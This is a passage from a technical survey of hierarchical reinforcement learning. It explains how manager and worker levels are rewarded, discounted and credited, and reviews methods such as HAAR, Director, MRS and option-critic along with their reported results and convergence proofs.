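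The second FMH task departs from strict reward hiding. Three workers have to cover three target landmarks among six without colliding, and only the manager can see which landmarks are targets. Workers that collide lose a point each, but collisions don't affect the manager's reward. Each level therefore receives the part of the environment reward that it can best control. FMH covered more than twice as many targets as MADDPG, and both shared-reward methods had over four times as many collisions as FMH. In the shared-reward teams, every agent was penalized for every collision, so some of FMH's advantage may come from penalizing only the agents involved.

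### Recent mixed rewards

*HRL4AG* is a delivery dispatcher that mixes the two rewards directly. Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System*, use a manager to decide whether a drone or a ground vehicle should carry each order. Workers then score the available vehicles, and the system assigns the best matches. A worker's reward is

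r_worker = r_env + α r_goal

where r_env is the reward for the whole system's deliveries and α is a weight. The goal reward is positive if the order goes to the type of vehicle that the manager preferred, and negative otherwise.

When Lei and colleagues removed the goal reward, so that the manager and workers learned from the same global signal, the system picked up and delivered noticeably fewer orders. They attribute the drop to credit assignment, since one worker's choice has little visible effect on a citywide total. The experiment supports adding a goal reward to an environment reward, but it provides no evidence for adding an environment reward to a goal reward, because they did not test workers that learned from the goal reward alone.

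*ARISE* (2026), a method for training language models to solve problems using selected skills, gives the goal reward only when the answer is correct. A correct answer earns 1 point, or 2 if it uses a selected skill. An incorrect answer earns nothing, even if the model used the skill as intended.

This rule prevents the model from earning points for applying skills that don't lead to a solution. But it gives no credit for executing a badly chosen skill well, which is the case reward hiding was designed for. The extra point also doesn't depend on whether the skill helped, so a model that could have solved the problem unaided still earns it for using one.

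### Paying the worker from the manager's advantage

Another approach replaces the comparison between goal and result with the manager's own estimate of how things went. Li and colleagues' method, HAAR, has an upper level that picks one of six skills by its index and runs it for *k* steps. The worker's reward for each of those steps is

r_worker = (1/k) [ R + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

where *R* is the environment reward collected over the *k* steps, and *V* is the manager's estimate of a state's value. The expression in brackets estimates the advantage of the manager's choice. If the worker collects no reward but moves the ant from a state worth 40 to one worth 50, then with γ = 0.99 the advantage is 9.5. With *k* = 10, each step earns 0.95. The worker is thus rewarded for progress that the manager recognises, without any distance or goal space.

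Li and colleagues show that under certain conditions, a worker that improves on this reward also improves the whole agent's return. Each of the manager's advantages adds the value of the next state and subtracts the value of the current one, so the intermediate values cancel over an episode, leaving the difference between the new return and the old one. The proof requires that each level's learning algorithm reliably improves its own objective, that one level stays fixed while the other learns, and that the discount factors are close to 1. In practice, HAAR updates both levels from the same data. Updating them this way in a test on Ant Maze reached the same success rate as alternating updates in about half the time.

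The clearest comparison for HAAR is with SNN4HRL, which starts from the same pre-trained skills but freezes them. Averaged over five runs, HAAR learned faster and ended with higher scores on Ant Maze, Swimmer Maze and Ant Gather, so adapting the skills to the task helped. HAAR also shortens its skills during training, but this mostly affected the speed of learning, not the final result.

HAAR's worker receives a reward based on the task, which might lead it to ignore the manager. HAAR guards against this with information hiding instead of reward hiding. The worker observes the ant's joint readings and the chosen skill, but not the walls or the target, so it depends on the manager for directions.

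*Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Alippi and Cini, 2025) extends the approach to teams with up to three levels. In its method, HiMPo, each worker's reward is its sub-manager's advantage divided by the number of steps the goal lasts. Workers receive no environment reward directly. A sub-manager receives a share of the top manager's advantage plus the environment reward of the worker it instructed. Without the environment reward, every goal it set in the same period would earn the same reward, however well each worker did. Marzi and colleagues adopted this scheme because designing a separate goal reward for each level is laborious and can make training harder.

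These methods avoid the loopholes of distance and cosine rewards but have other problems. The worker's reward does not depend on whether the result matches the goal, so a worker can earn more by disobeying if that leads to a better state. HAAR also gives all *k* steps the same reward, which does not show the worker which action helped. Both methods depend on the manager's critic, which has no basis for valuing one state above another until the agent has found some environment reward. Until then, the worker's reward carries almost no information. HAAR needs its pre-trained skills to get past this stage, and Li and colleagues report that the choice of those skills dramatically affects performance.

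## How the manager learns from environment reward

The manager's critic, on which methods such as HAAR depend, learns from the environment reward, added up over the life of each goal.

### From ten steps to one experience

Suppose the ant is walking towards its target with a goal horizon of 10, and the environment reward is minus its distance from the target. Over ten steps the distance falls from 8.0 to 7.1, so the rewards run from −8.0 to −7.1 and add up to −75.5. The worker stores ten records of this stretch. The manager stores one:

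(s_t, g_t, R, s_{t+c}), where R = −75.5

Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, set out the usual way to learn from such records. An action-value function Q(s, g) estimates the return from setting goal *g* in state *s*. Training moves Q(s_t, g_t) towards the target

R + γ Q(s_{t+c}, g′)

where *g′* is the goal that the manager's current policy would set in the state where the ten steps ended. If Q values that goal at −600 and γ is 0.99, the target is −75.5 − 594 = −669.5. If the old estimate for the original goal was −700, training raises it, and the manager becomes more likely to set that goal in similar states.

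The worker's ten actions do not appear in the target, and neither does the question of whether the ant reached its goal. (FuN's transition policy gradient is different, because it compares the goal with the movement that followed.)

### Discounting on two timescales

The manager applies the discount factor γ once per decision, while a flat agent applies it once per step. For a manager with a horizon of 10 steps, a reward 1,000 steps away is 100 decisions away. With γ = 0.99, that reward keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its weight for the manager and 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, for a flat agent.

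Most of the hierarchy's apparently large advantage comes from the choice of γ, since a flat agent can use 0.999 per step and give the distant reward the same weight as the manager does. The remaining advantage is that the reward has to pass through fewer updates. Each update copies value back by one record, from the end state to the start state, so a reward 1,000 steps away needs a chain of 100 updates to reach the manager's first decision and 1,000 to reach the flat agent's first action. Each update relies on an estimate, and errors can build up along the chain.

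| Agent | Discount factor | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away | Updates in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager, *c* = 10 | 0.99 per decision | 37% | 100 |
| Flat | 0.99 per step | 0.004% | 1,000 |
| Flat | 0.999 per step | 37% | 1,000 |
| Flat, with ten-step returns | 0.999 per step | 37% | 100 |

The last row describes a flat agent that adds up ten rewards before it uses its value function, so its target looks almost the same as the manager's. But as Nachum and colleagues point out, the flat agent credits the ten rewards to the first of its ten actions, while the manager credits them to a goal that was in force throughout. The chain lengths are exact only when the values are stored in a table. Updating a neural network also changes its estimates for similar states, which can shorten the chain or spread an error.

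Comparing a manager with a flat agent that has the same γ therefore changes both the hierarchy and how far ahead the agent looks. FuN's manager sets a goal at every step, so it doesn't look further ahead than a flat agent with the same γ. Its designers instead set its γ to 0.999. Carta and colleagues kept that value for the manager in their version and used 0.99 for the worker.

If goals vary in length, a fixed discount per decision distorts the manager's choices. At 0.99 per decision, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 8% of its weight when goals last four steps and 78% when they last 40. A manager that expects positive rewards could then raise its estimated return just by setting longer goals. Murphy avoids this by discounting every step, so that a goal lasting Δ steps has the target

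r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γ^(Δ−1) r_Δ + γ^Δ V(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of the state in which the manager chooses again. Long and short goals then lead to the same weight for the same delay.

Murphy also shows that the manager may not need its own critic. If the worker's critic estimates the environment return for each state and goal, the manager can average those estimates over the goals it might set, weighting each by the probability of setting that goal. Most feudal systems cannot do this, because their workers' critics estimate the goal reward instead.

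### What a fixed goal horizon costs

With a fixed horizon, a worker can reach its goal before the manager sets a new one. If the ant reaches its target after six steps, its reward for the next four depends on staying there. In *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024) saw workers jitter around a goal they had already reached. The agent also jittered while collecting experience, which made its paths longer and less rewarding. They stopped the jittering by ending the worker's practice runs when it reached the goal.

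The opposite problem is that the manager cannot respond to what happens between its decisions. If a door closes one step after the manager tells the worker to go through it, the manager cannot change the goal for another nine steps. The worker observes the closed door at once, but its reward still depends on reaching the other side. The delay matters most in tasks that need quick, well-timed movements. Schiewer and colleagues found that their two-level agent fell furthest behind a flat one on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. In recordings, the two-level agent had learned to move each leg but often failed to coordinate them. The researchers suspect that the upper level reacted too slowly.

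A shorter horizon would reduce both problems, but it would also lengthen the chain of updates. No single horizon suits every situation, since *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, the best number of steps per high-level decision grows with the distance to the final destination. Its method, GITA, therefore gives the value function the number of steps as an extra input. GITA samples many step counts during training, mostly short ones, and trains a single high-level policy on all of them, with more weight on the timescales that suit each pair of state and destination. *When to Re-Plan* (2026) describes the same trade-off in horizon length inside a recurrent reasoning network, where a goal that lasts too long becomes outdated as the worker's internal state changes.

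A goal's distance and its duration are separate choices. Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2025), in *MRS*, illustrate this with a simulated point that follows a path by aiming at slightly misplaced goals. When the goals are close, the point follows bends accurately but wobbles, because a small error in a nearby goal changes the point's heading a lot. When the goals are distant, the point moves smoothly but cuts corners.

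### Ending a goal on success or on an event

The 1992 maze learner had no fixed horizon, because a manager chose again whenever the agent entered a new region. HAC ends a goal when the worker reaches it and uses *H* only as a time limit. Both rules need a clear test of whether the goal has been reached or the region has changed. Positions and regions provide such a test, but a learned vector may not.

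The alternative is to learn when to stop. In Murphy's design, where the lower level declares itself done, a second model estimates the probability σ that the goal has really been met. The reward for the final step is

σ r + (1 − σ) r_min

where *r* is the ordinary environment reward and r_min is the lowest reward possible. A worker that gives up early and calls the goal finished is thus likely to pay for it. The design has a weak point in σ itself, which needs some independent evidence of success to learn from. Murphy notes that a model trained on its own estimates would learn nothing.

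Learned goal lengths also tend to collapse, as they did in option-critic. To prevent this, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) penalizes any goal that lasts a single turn. A second limit, based on the number of turns in an episode and the number of goals a task needs, discourages very long goals. The average goal lasted 4.02 turns in one setting and 2.91 in another. Both limits are rules of thumb fixed in advance, with no test of other values, so the designer still constrains goal length by hand, though less tightly than with a single fixed length.

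### Director's manager

Director keeps the fixed horizon, set at eight steps, but trains the manager on experience imagined by a world model. The model learns from the replay buffer to predict the next state and the environment reward. The manager and worker then act inside the model for 16 steps, starting from stored states.

To train the manager, Director keeps every eighth imagined state and adds up the predicted rewards in between. A 16-step imagined run therefore contains two of the manager's decisions. If the model predicts a reward of 1 at each of the last three steps, the total is 0 for the first goal and 3 for the second. A critic estimates the rewards that would follow step 16, and the first goal gets credit for later rewards through a blend of the predicted rewards and the critic's estimates. The ant maze episodes described below last 3,000 steps, or 375 goals, so almost all credit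 for a distant reward comes from the critic's estimates.

The current manager and worker generate every imagined run, so the data are on-policy, and Hafner and colleagues do not need the corrections that HIRO applies to its stored experience. However, the runs are only as accurate as the world model.

Director uses the same discount factor as DreamerV2, γ = 0.99, but applies it to the shortened sequence, once per goal. A reward 1,000 steps away is therefore 125 decisions away and keeps 28% of its weight. If the discount were applied at every step, the reward would keep only 0.004%. When Director beats DreamerV2 on a long task, some of the difference may come from discounting distant rewards less.

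### Paying the manager to explore

Environment reward is not the manager's only income. Director adds an exploration bonus, which is the squared error when the goal autoencoder compresses and reconstructs an imagined state:

r_expl = ‖dec(z) − s‖²

Here *z* is the code for state *s* and dec(z) is its reconstruction. Because the autoencoder trains on states from the replay buffer, it reconstructs familiar states well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the manager receives more reward for goals that lead to new states.

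Separate critics estimate the task return and the exploration return. Director divides each return by a running estimate of its standard deviation, which puts the two on a similar scale whatever the size of the raw rewards. It then combines them with weights of 1.0 for the task and 0.1 for exploration.

Hafner and colleagues thought the bonus was necessary because the worker is best at reaching the states it has practised most. Without a bonus for going further, the agent might keep returning to those states, and the worker would practise them even more. Unlike FuN's manager, this manager can also learn from the bonus before the agent has found any task reward.

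An ablation supports this for hard exploration tasks. Director needed the manager's novelty bonus to learn the ant maze, but did as well without it on standard benchmarks, which mostly involve short horizons. Success in the ant maze therefore supports training the manager on environment reward and novelty together, but does not show that environment reward alone would have been enough.

*DHP* (Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri, 2025) describes a related agent in which a separate exploring manager collects data before the task's own manager takes over. With an ordinary novelty bonus, which rewards unfamiliar states, the agent travelled to states that its model represented poorly and stayed near them, and the resulting data led to worse plans. DHP instead rewards unfamiliar movements, measured by how badly a network reconstructs a stretch of the agent's path. MRS has a similar bonus, and did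 better with it than with Director's on four control tasks, with an exploration phase followed by a million steps of training on the task.

### Ant mazes and pads

Hafner and colleagues tested Director on two sets of tasks with very rare rewards. In the first, the ant has to cross one of four mazes of increasing difficulty. Unlike HIRO's ant, Director's ant has no map coordinates, only a first-person camera and the sensors in its own body. It earns a reward only while it touches a fixed target. The walls have different colours to help it find its way.

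The second set, Visual Pin Pad, removes the difficulty of walking. The agent moves a square around a flat room and must step on three to six coloured pads in the right order. It earns 10 points for a complete sequence and nothing for a partial one. The screen shows which pads it has already stepped on, so the task does not test memory.

They compared Director with DreamerV2 and with Plan2Explore, a flat agent whose exploration bonus is the disagreement among several predictive models. They gave Plan2Explore's task and exploration returns the same weights as Director's. Each agent had five runs per task.

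| Task | DreamerV2 | Plan2Explore | Director |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest ant maze | Succeeds | Early progress, then stalls | Succeeds |
| Three larger ant mazes | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Three pads | Sometimes finds the sequence | Much better than DreamerV2 | Succeeds |
| Four pads | Fails | Some reward | Succeeds |
| Five pads | Fails | Struggles | Succeeds |
| Six pads | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |

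Plan2Explore is the more informative baseline because it has an exploration bonus but no manager. In the ant maze, it explored one joint movement at a time and often flipped the robot over. On the pads, where it could not fall, it got further but still failed on the longest sequence. Director without its manager's bonus also failed in the ant maze, so neither the bonus nor the hierarchy was enough alone there. However, Plan2Explore and Director measure novelty differently, and no flat agent in the comparison explored in longer stretches.

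Hafner and colleagues ran Director on standard benchmarks only to check that the hierarchy did no harm where long-term planning is unnecessary. Director used the same settings throughout and matched DreamerV2 when its worker also received task reward. Its computation took about 20% longer than DreamerV2's. The agents were trained less often than in earlier work on DreamerV2's predecessor. This made the runs faster, but the agents needed more experience, so the scores are not comparable with those published earlier.

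### Goals at several distances

MRS builds on Director and tries to make its manager more precise. It replaces the goal autoencoder with four networks that generate states 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps ahead of the current one. A fifth network keeps Director's unrestricted goals. Every eight steps, regardless of how far ahead the last goal was, the manager proposes one goal from each network and chooses among the five.

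The table shows average episode scores over four runs, with the standard deviation. Higher is better, including for the negative scores.

| Task | MRS | Director | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 866 ± 29 | 435 ± 129 | 922 ± 6 |
| Quadruped Run | 925 ± 19 | 719 ± 20 | 937 ± 15 |
| Hopper Hop | 511 ± 56 | 380 ± 55 | 487 ± 85 |
| Fetch Push | −36 ± 8 | −52 ± 9 | −87 ± 7 |
| Ant Maze, medium | 2299 ± 296 | 2035 ± 470 | 0 ± 0 |
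| Ant Maze, large | 2224 ± 395 | 1982 ± 280 | 0 ± 0 |

The maze results confirm Director's advantage over flat agents on such tasks. They come from a different group and use a newer baseline, DreamerV3, though it had no added exploration bonus. MRS's gain in the mazes is smaller than the variation between runs. Its gains on the running tasks are much clearer and remove most of Director's deficit there. DreamerV3 trained four times as often as Director and MRS.

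Agents trained with goals at only one distance did worse than MRS on all three running and hopping tasks in the table, which suggests that variety helps. But the manager's choice among distances may matter less than its designers propose. When they allowed a trained MRS agent only unrestricted goals, it still scored 846 on Cheetah Run, close to its usual 861 and almost twice Director's score. On that task, variety seems to have helped mainly during training. The same restriction lowered the Hopper Hop score from 497 to 401, so the choice of distance mattered more there.

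### When the upper level exploits its model

Director's world model predicts every step, though the manager needs only every eighth state. A model that predicted the result of a whole goal at once would let the manager look much further ahead with the same amount of computation. *Forecaster* (Jiralerspong, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2023) adds such a model to Director. Given a state and a goal, it predicts where the agent will be eight steps later and how much reward it will have collected. The manager samples several goals, predicts the result of each, and repeats this from each predicted state to build a tree. It then sets the first goal on the most rewarding path.

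Forecaster made a modest gain over Director in tests on two ant mazes. It learned the medium maze from less experience and did about as well on the small one. Reusing its long-step model from the small maze also sped up learning in the medium maze, compared with reusing only the manager and worker.

Schiewer and colleagues had less success with a two-level agent whose upper level outputs a compressed description of several actions. The upper level has its own world model, which predicts the state and average reward that follow. On four navigation and robotics tasks, the agent at best matched a flat agent with the same kind of world model.

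They traced the problem to *model exploitation*, in which an agent learns to get reward from errors in its model. In one navigation task, entering the target area earned 1 point and ended the episode. At the edge of the area, the upper model sometimes predicted that the agent would earn the point without the episode ending, so the upper level planned to collect it repeatedly. In the real task, the agent went straight to the target and then hovered just outside it. Real experience normally corrects such errors, but here the upper level could output descriptions that matched no sequence of actions in the training data. Limiting the upper level to a short list of choices would have prevented this, but the versions they tried performed poorly.

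The same failure appears in systems that plan towards a picture of the desired result, with no environment reward. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added an upper level to LeWorldModel, a flat planner, and left the original model frozen. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, this lowered success from 52.7% to 38.7% when the desired result was 50 steps away. The same lower level succeeded 73.3% of the time with intermediate goals taken from real recordings, so the upper level's goals were the main problem. The upper level had chosen sequences that the model predicted would end very close to the desired result, but the first step in them was a poor target.

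Keeping the search close to movements from the training data raised success to 48.7%. Committing to the whole sequence of goals at the start, instead of replanning along the way, raised it to 64.0%. At 75 steps, however, committing did worse than replanning (22.0% against 32.7%).

Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, got much better results by training all the levels together. Each level predicts further ahead than the one below it, in its own learned space, which tends to drop details that change too fast to predict. In an ant maze seen through a camera, using three levels raised success from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation needed for planning. They also tested a version in which all levels share one space, as in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026). It beat the flat planner on average in all four simulated environments, but its success rate in the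 ant maze was only about half of H-JEPA's.

H-JEPA's three-level version still did badly on Push-T. Zhang and colleagues think the recordings were too short, because a three-level model needs long unbroken stretches of experience and only 58% of the data the flat model used met that requirement.

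## Assigning credit between manager and worker

The environment reward that trains a manager depends on both the goal it set and how well the worker carried out that goal. After a poor result, the manager may need to set a different goal, or the worker may need more practice at the same one.

### Four cases

A goal is good if reaching it would help with the task, and bad otherwise. The worker may or may not reach either kind of goal, which gives four cases. The last column of the table shows what happens if the manager and worker both learn only from the environment return.

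| Case | What the manager should learn | What the worker should learn | Effect of a shared return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good goal, reached | Set it again | Repeat these actions for this goal | A high return reinforces both, correctly |
| Good goal, missed | Keep setting it for now | Act differently for this goal | A low return wrongly discourages the goal |
| Bad goal, reached | Stop setting it | Repeat these actions for this goal | A low return wrongly discourages the actions |
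| Bad goal, missed | Stop setting it | Act differently for this goal | A low return discourages both, but a lucky high one reinforces both |

A separate goal reward trains the worker correctly in all four cases (a good or bad goal, reached or missed), because it depends only on whether the worker reached the goal. The manager is harder to train correctly because the environment reward shows whether a goal was good only if the worker reached it. Otherwise the reward reflects wherever the worker ended up, so a good goal and a bad one can bring the manager the same reward.

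Klissarov and colleagues point out that knowing whether the agent completed a segment of a task narrows the search for lower-level mistakes. This helps correct the worker, but it does not show whether the manager's goal was worth setting when the worker misses it.

### Two rules that can both fail

Suppose the manager can choose between two goals. The reward is 1 if the worker reaches goal A, 0.3 if it reaches goal B, and 0 if it fails. The worker currently succeeds in 10% of its attempts at A and 90% of its attempts at B.

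If the manager averages over every attempt, A is worth 0.10 and B is worth 0.27, so it chooses B. B is the better choice at the worker's current skill. But if the worker could learn to reach A 90% of the time, A would be worth 0.90, while B can never be worth more than 0.30. The manager will not prefer A until the worker reaches it more than 27% of the time, and until then the worker gets little practice at it. If the manager picks a goal at random 10% of the time, the worker attempts A about 50 times in 1,000 goals and reaches it about five times. The problem is milder when the goals need similar skills, because practice at B then also makes the worker better at A.

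The manager could instead learn only from goals that the worker reached, as in the 1992 maze learner. It would then value A at 1 and B at 0.3, so it would choose A and the worker would get to practise reaching it. However, the manager would assign the same values if A lay behind a door that the worker could get through only once in 100 attempts, however long it practised. The manager would keep choosing A and receive an average reward of 0.01 per goal, instead of the 0.27 it would get from choosing B.

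The average over all attempts measures what the present worker can earn, while the average over successes measures what a perfect worker could earn. The manager needs an estimate of what this worker could earn after more practice, which neither average provides. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* that HAC's relabelling trains each level as though the levels below were already optimal, which on its own would favour A. HAC's penalties for goals missed in tests bring the values closer to the worker's actual success rate.

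### One return for both levels

Another approach is to train both levels on the environment return without first deciding which of them deserves the credit. Let π_M(g | s) be the probability that the manager sets goal *g* in state *s*, and π_W(a | s, g) the probability that the worker then takes action *a*. The probability of a whole episode is the product of all its goal probabilities, all its action probabilities and the environment's own transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on either network's weights, so they disappear from the gradient, which leaves

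∇J = E[ R × ( Σ ∇ log π_M(g | s) + Σ ∇ log π_W(a | s, g) ) ]

Here *J* is the expected return, *R* is the return of one episode, and E is the average over episodes. The first sum runs over the goals in the episode and the second over the actions, and the same *R* multiplies both.

Averaged over enough episodes, the formula gives the exact gradient of the expected return for both levels, because an episode with probability *P* contributes P × R to the expected return, and the gradient of *P* is *P* times the gradient of log *P*. The worker's good and bad luck averages out in the manager's part, and the worker's part accounts for the manager's choices.

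For the two goals above, let *q* be the probability that the manager chooses A, and let p_A and p_B be the worker's success rates. The expected return is

J = q × p_A + (1 − q) × 0.3 × p_B

Suppose the manager chooses each goal half the time. Moving one percentage point of its choices from B to A then lowers the expected return by 0.0017. Raising the worker's success rate by one percentage point adds 0.005 at A and 0.0015 at B. But the gradient also makes the manager choose A less often. Once A's share has fallen to 5%, the same improvement adds only 0.0005 at A, compared with 0.00285 at B. The manager and worker therefore settle on B, even though the gradient is correct for their current behavior at every stage.

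The return *R* is also a noisy learning signal. When the manager chooses each goal half the time, the average return is 0.185. A common way to reduce noise is to subtract this average from *R*. A miss at either A or B then gives −0.185, and the update discourages the goal and the actions equally. The choice of goal accounts for only 13% of the variance in the return, and whether the worker reached it accounts for the other 87%. Most of what the manager learns from one episode is therefore noise from the worker. In an episode with 100 goals and 1,000 actions, the simplest version of the method multiplies all 1,100 gradients by the same number.

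A critic that estimates the value of each goal can separate the two contributions. The manager's share is the value of its goal minus the average return, and the worker's share is the actual return minus the value of the goal:

| Outcome | Return minus average | Manager's share | Worker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reached | +0.815 | −0.085 | +0.900 |
| A missed | −0.185 | −0.085 | −0.100 |
| B reached | +0.115 | +0.085 | +0.030 |
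| B missed | −0.185 | +0.085 | −0.270 |

The two kinds of miss now have different effects, and the manager's share no longer depends on the worker's luck. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, use a similar subtraction for their sub-policies and report that it substantially improved performance on Atari games. The subtraction is only as good as the critic's estimates. The manager's share for A is also still negative, so less noise makes the manager settle on B more reliably.

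### How a shared objective collapses

Option-critic trains all its parts on the environment return and tends to collapse, with its options shrinking to single actions or one option taking over the whole task. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) points out that in both cases the agent becomes equivalent to a flat one.

The shrinking follows from how the agent learns when to stop an option. After each step, option-critic changes the probability of stopping option *o* in state *s* in proportion to

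−[ Q(s, o) − V(s) ]

where Q(s, o) is the value of continuing and V(s) is the value of letting the upper level choose again. Suppose two options are worth 5.0 and 4.9, and the upper level always picks the better one, so V(s) is 5.0. If the worse option is running, the bracket is −0.1 and its stopping probability rises. If the better option is running, the bracket is zero and nothing changes. The bracket is never positive, so no update lowers a stopping probability again. As the estimates shift during training, each option looks slightly worse than the other at some point, and both come to stop more and more often. An upper level that sometimes chooses at random makes V(s) a little lower, which gives the better option a small push in the opposite direction.

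The takeover by one option has a simpler cause. A single sub-policy that observes the full state can solve the whole task, so dividing the work does not increase the return. *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* (2022) notes that option-critic updates only the option that produced the action. An option with an early lead may therefore get more practice and extend its lead, as goal B does in the example.

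In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) analyse the stopping rule that this training approaches. They prove that if the upper level and the stopping rule use the same value estimates, and V(s) is the value of the best option, every option stops at every step. The agent is then equivalent to a flat agent whose actions are pairs of an option and an ordinary action.

Liu and Jing also consider an upper level that explores by favouring rarely tried options, while the stopping rule uses the plain estimates. The rule can then keep the current option running when the upper level would have tried another. In one example they construct, with two options of two actions each, the total reward lost after *T* steps is at least (T − 2)/64. If every option stops at every step, the loss is at most 64 ln T plus about 2. After a million steps, the loss is at least 15,625 with the learned rule and at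 most about 886 with stopping at every step. This is a worst case, and they give another example in which the learned rule does better.

Liu and Jing's experiments suggest that an options agent can score well even after its options have collapsed. They used FourRooms, a small grid of four connected rooms also used by Bacon and colleagues. In a version that penalizes the agent for every step, increasing the number of options from one to eight cut the expected number of steps to the target from 962.5 to 117.4. When they forced every option to stop after one step, the same increase cut the number from 963.2 to 122.5. The benefit of having more options therefore did not depend on options lasting longer than one step.

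The extra options instead made up for poor exploration. With option-critic's original settings, a tiny early advantage could lock a sub-policy into one action in a given state, and it then stopped learning there. In one version of the task, a typical option was locked into a wrong action in 59% of states, but with eight options, all of them were wrong in only 4%. In a version that gave reward only for reaching the target, adding random actions during the second half of training cut a single option's average from 306.7 steps to 55.4. Bacon and colleagues had run their flat actor-critic baseline with the same near-deterministic setting, so the same fault may partly explain option-critic's lead over it. Liu and Jing's evidence about locked states comes only from a small grid where they could calculate every correct action, though random actions also made a single option far more effective in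 two small neural-network versions.

### Keeping the options apart

Several methods counteract the collapse:

- **A margin.** On Atari games, Bacon and colleagues add 0.01 to the bracket in the stopping rule. If the current option is only 0.005 worse than the best one, the bracket becomes +0.005 and the option becomes less likely to stop.
- **A switching cost.** *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) introduces a deliberation cost. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) interprets this cost as how much better another option must be before it replaces the current one.
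- **An entropy bonus.** Bacon and colleagues also penalise sub-policies that become nearly deterministic. This keeps them exploring but does not directly affect how long options last.
- **Predictable endings.** *The Termination Critic* (2019) trains options to end in predictable places and separates this from maximising reward. It reports that the method prevented options from collapsing onto the same policy.
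- **More tasks than options.** *Reusable Options through Gradient-based Meta Learning* trains a small set of options on a larger set of tasks, so that no option can specialise in one whole task and the agent has to combine them.

Margins and switching costs need careful tuning, and the right size depends on the scale of the rewards. If values range from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.01 favours the current option only when the choice is close, but a margin of 1 stops options from ever ending, which replaces one kind of collapse with the other. Liu and Jing regard both the deliberation cost and the Termination Critic as stopgaps, though they leave open whether a similar analysis could show that either helps.

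By contrast, a feudal goal reward gives the worker a reason to behave differently under different goals even when the task does not require it. But researchers still use option-critic's approach. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) applies option-critic's gradients to models that divide their work among specialised sub-networks.

### Passing reward back through time

An agent has to assign credit across time as well as between its levels. In *On Credit Assignment in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, de Vries, Moerland and Plaat (2022) study how a hierarchy passes reward back to earlier decisions. They start from a version of HAC that stores its values in tables and treats each state the agent reached as a goal it could have set. With a horizon of two steps, each state counts as a possible goal from the two states before it. The value of reaching it can therefore jump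 back one or two steps, regardless of the actions in between.

Their proof gives a formula for the number of routes through these jumps. There are 89 ways to cover ten steps in jumps of one or two, while a flat agent, which goes back one step at a time, has only one. The number soon becomes too large to calculate with, so their algorithm keeps only the longest jumps. This shortcut is a rule of thumb, and the proof does not show that it improves learning.

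The evidence for an improvement comes from small grid worlds, with 200 random seeds for each setting. Agents with two to four levels generally learned better policies than flat ones. The advantage remained when de Vries and colleagues adjusted the settings so that all agents passed reward back equally far, and when a flat policy collected the training data. But a flat agent that passed reward back without decay was often competitive, especially in smaller environments. Hierarchical agents often took longer to find the first reward. In one maze, a two-level agent's first episode averaged 5,000 steps, compared with 2,493 for the flat agent.

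These results support the idea that a hierarchy can carry reward over longer distances, although de Vries and colleagues could not fully separate this effect from the benefit of combining policies that have each learned part of the task. The results do not show how the manager should judge missed goals, because relabelling replaces every missed goal with one that the agent reached.

### Proofs of convergence

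Carvalho and colleagues proved that every level of a feudal hierarchy converges to the correct values with probability 1. The proof, which Carvalho describes in AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024), combines two results. A small change in the worker's policy causes only a small change in the environment the manager experiences, and Q-learning still converges in a changing environment if the changes settle down. The proof does not limit how long a manager might undervalue a goal before its values converge.

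Manenti and Iannelli treat the levels as two players, each trying to maximise its own return. The worker's actions determine what the manager's goals lead to, and the manager's goals determine what the worker has to do next. Their proof avoids two assumptions of the closest earlier one, which are that the worker's task does not depend on the manager's policy and that the length of each goal is random. Instead, it requires that:

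- rewards are bounded, and there are finitely many states, actions and goals
- both levels learn on-policy, and their policies change smoothly as their values change
- both levels try every available choice in every state infinitely often, while choosing the best one more and more reliably
- the manager's learning rate shrinks faster than the worker's, so that the ratio between them approaches zero

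The last condition means the worker has nearly adapted to the manager's current policy before that policy changes much. A further condition keeps the values bounded. Under these conditions, both levels converge to their optimal values.

Manenti and Iannelli conclude that this end point is both a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, and a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the manager chooses first and the worker responds as well as it can. The end point is optimal relative to the goals and goal reward that the designer chose, so the agent may still perform worse on the task than the best flat policy.

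In theory, the requirement to try every choice infinitely often resolves the example with goals A and B. The manager keeps setting A at least occasionally, so the worker eventually learns as much about A as it can. But training is finite, and if the manager rarely sets A, training may end long before the worker has learned that much. In Manenti and Iannelli's grid-world test, a higher manager learning rate made the agent converge sooner, but too high a rate kept it from reaching the best policy. Each setting had only five runs.

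### The two levels as nested problems

A bilevel problem is an optimisation problem that contains another one. In a feudal agent, the manager looks for the best goals, assuming the worker will do its best with each one. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses this form for robots, with a learned planner above a controller that solves for continuous movements. According to the paper, each level's solution depends on the other's, so neither can be found in isolation.

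Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL*, turn the assumption about the worker into a penalty. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, their objective adds this to the manager's reward for each goal:

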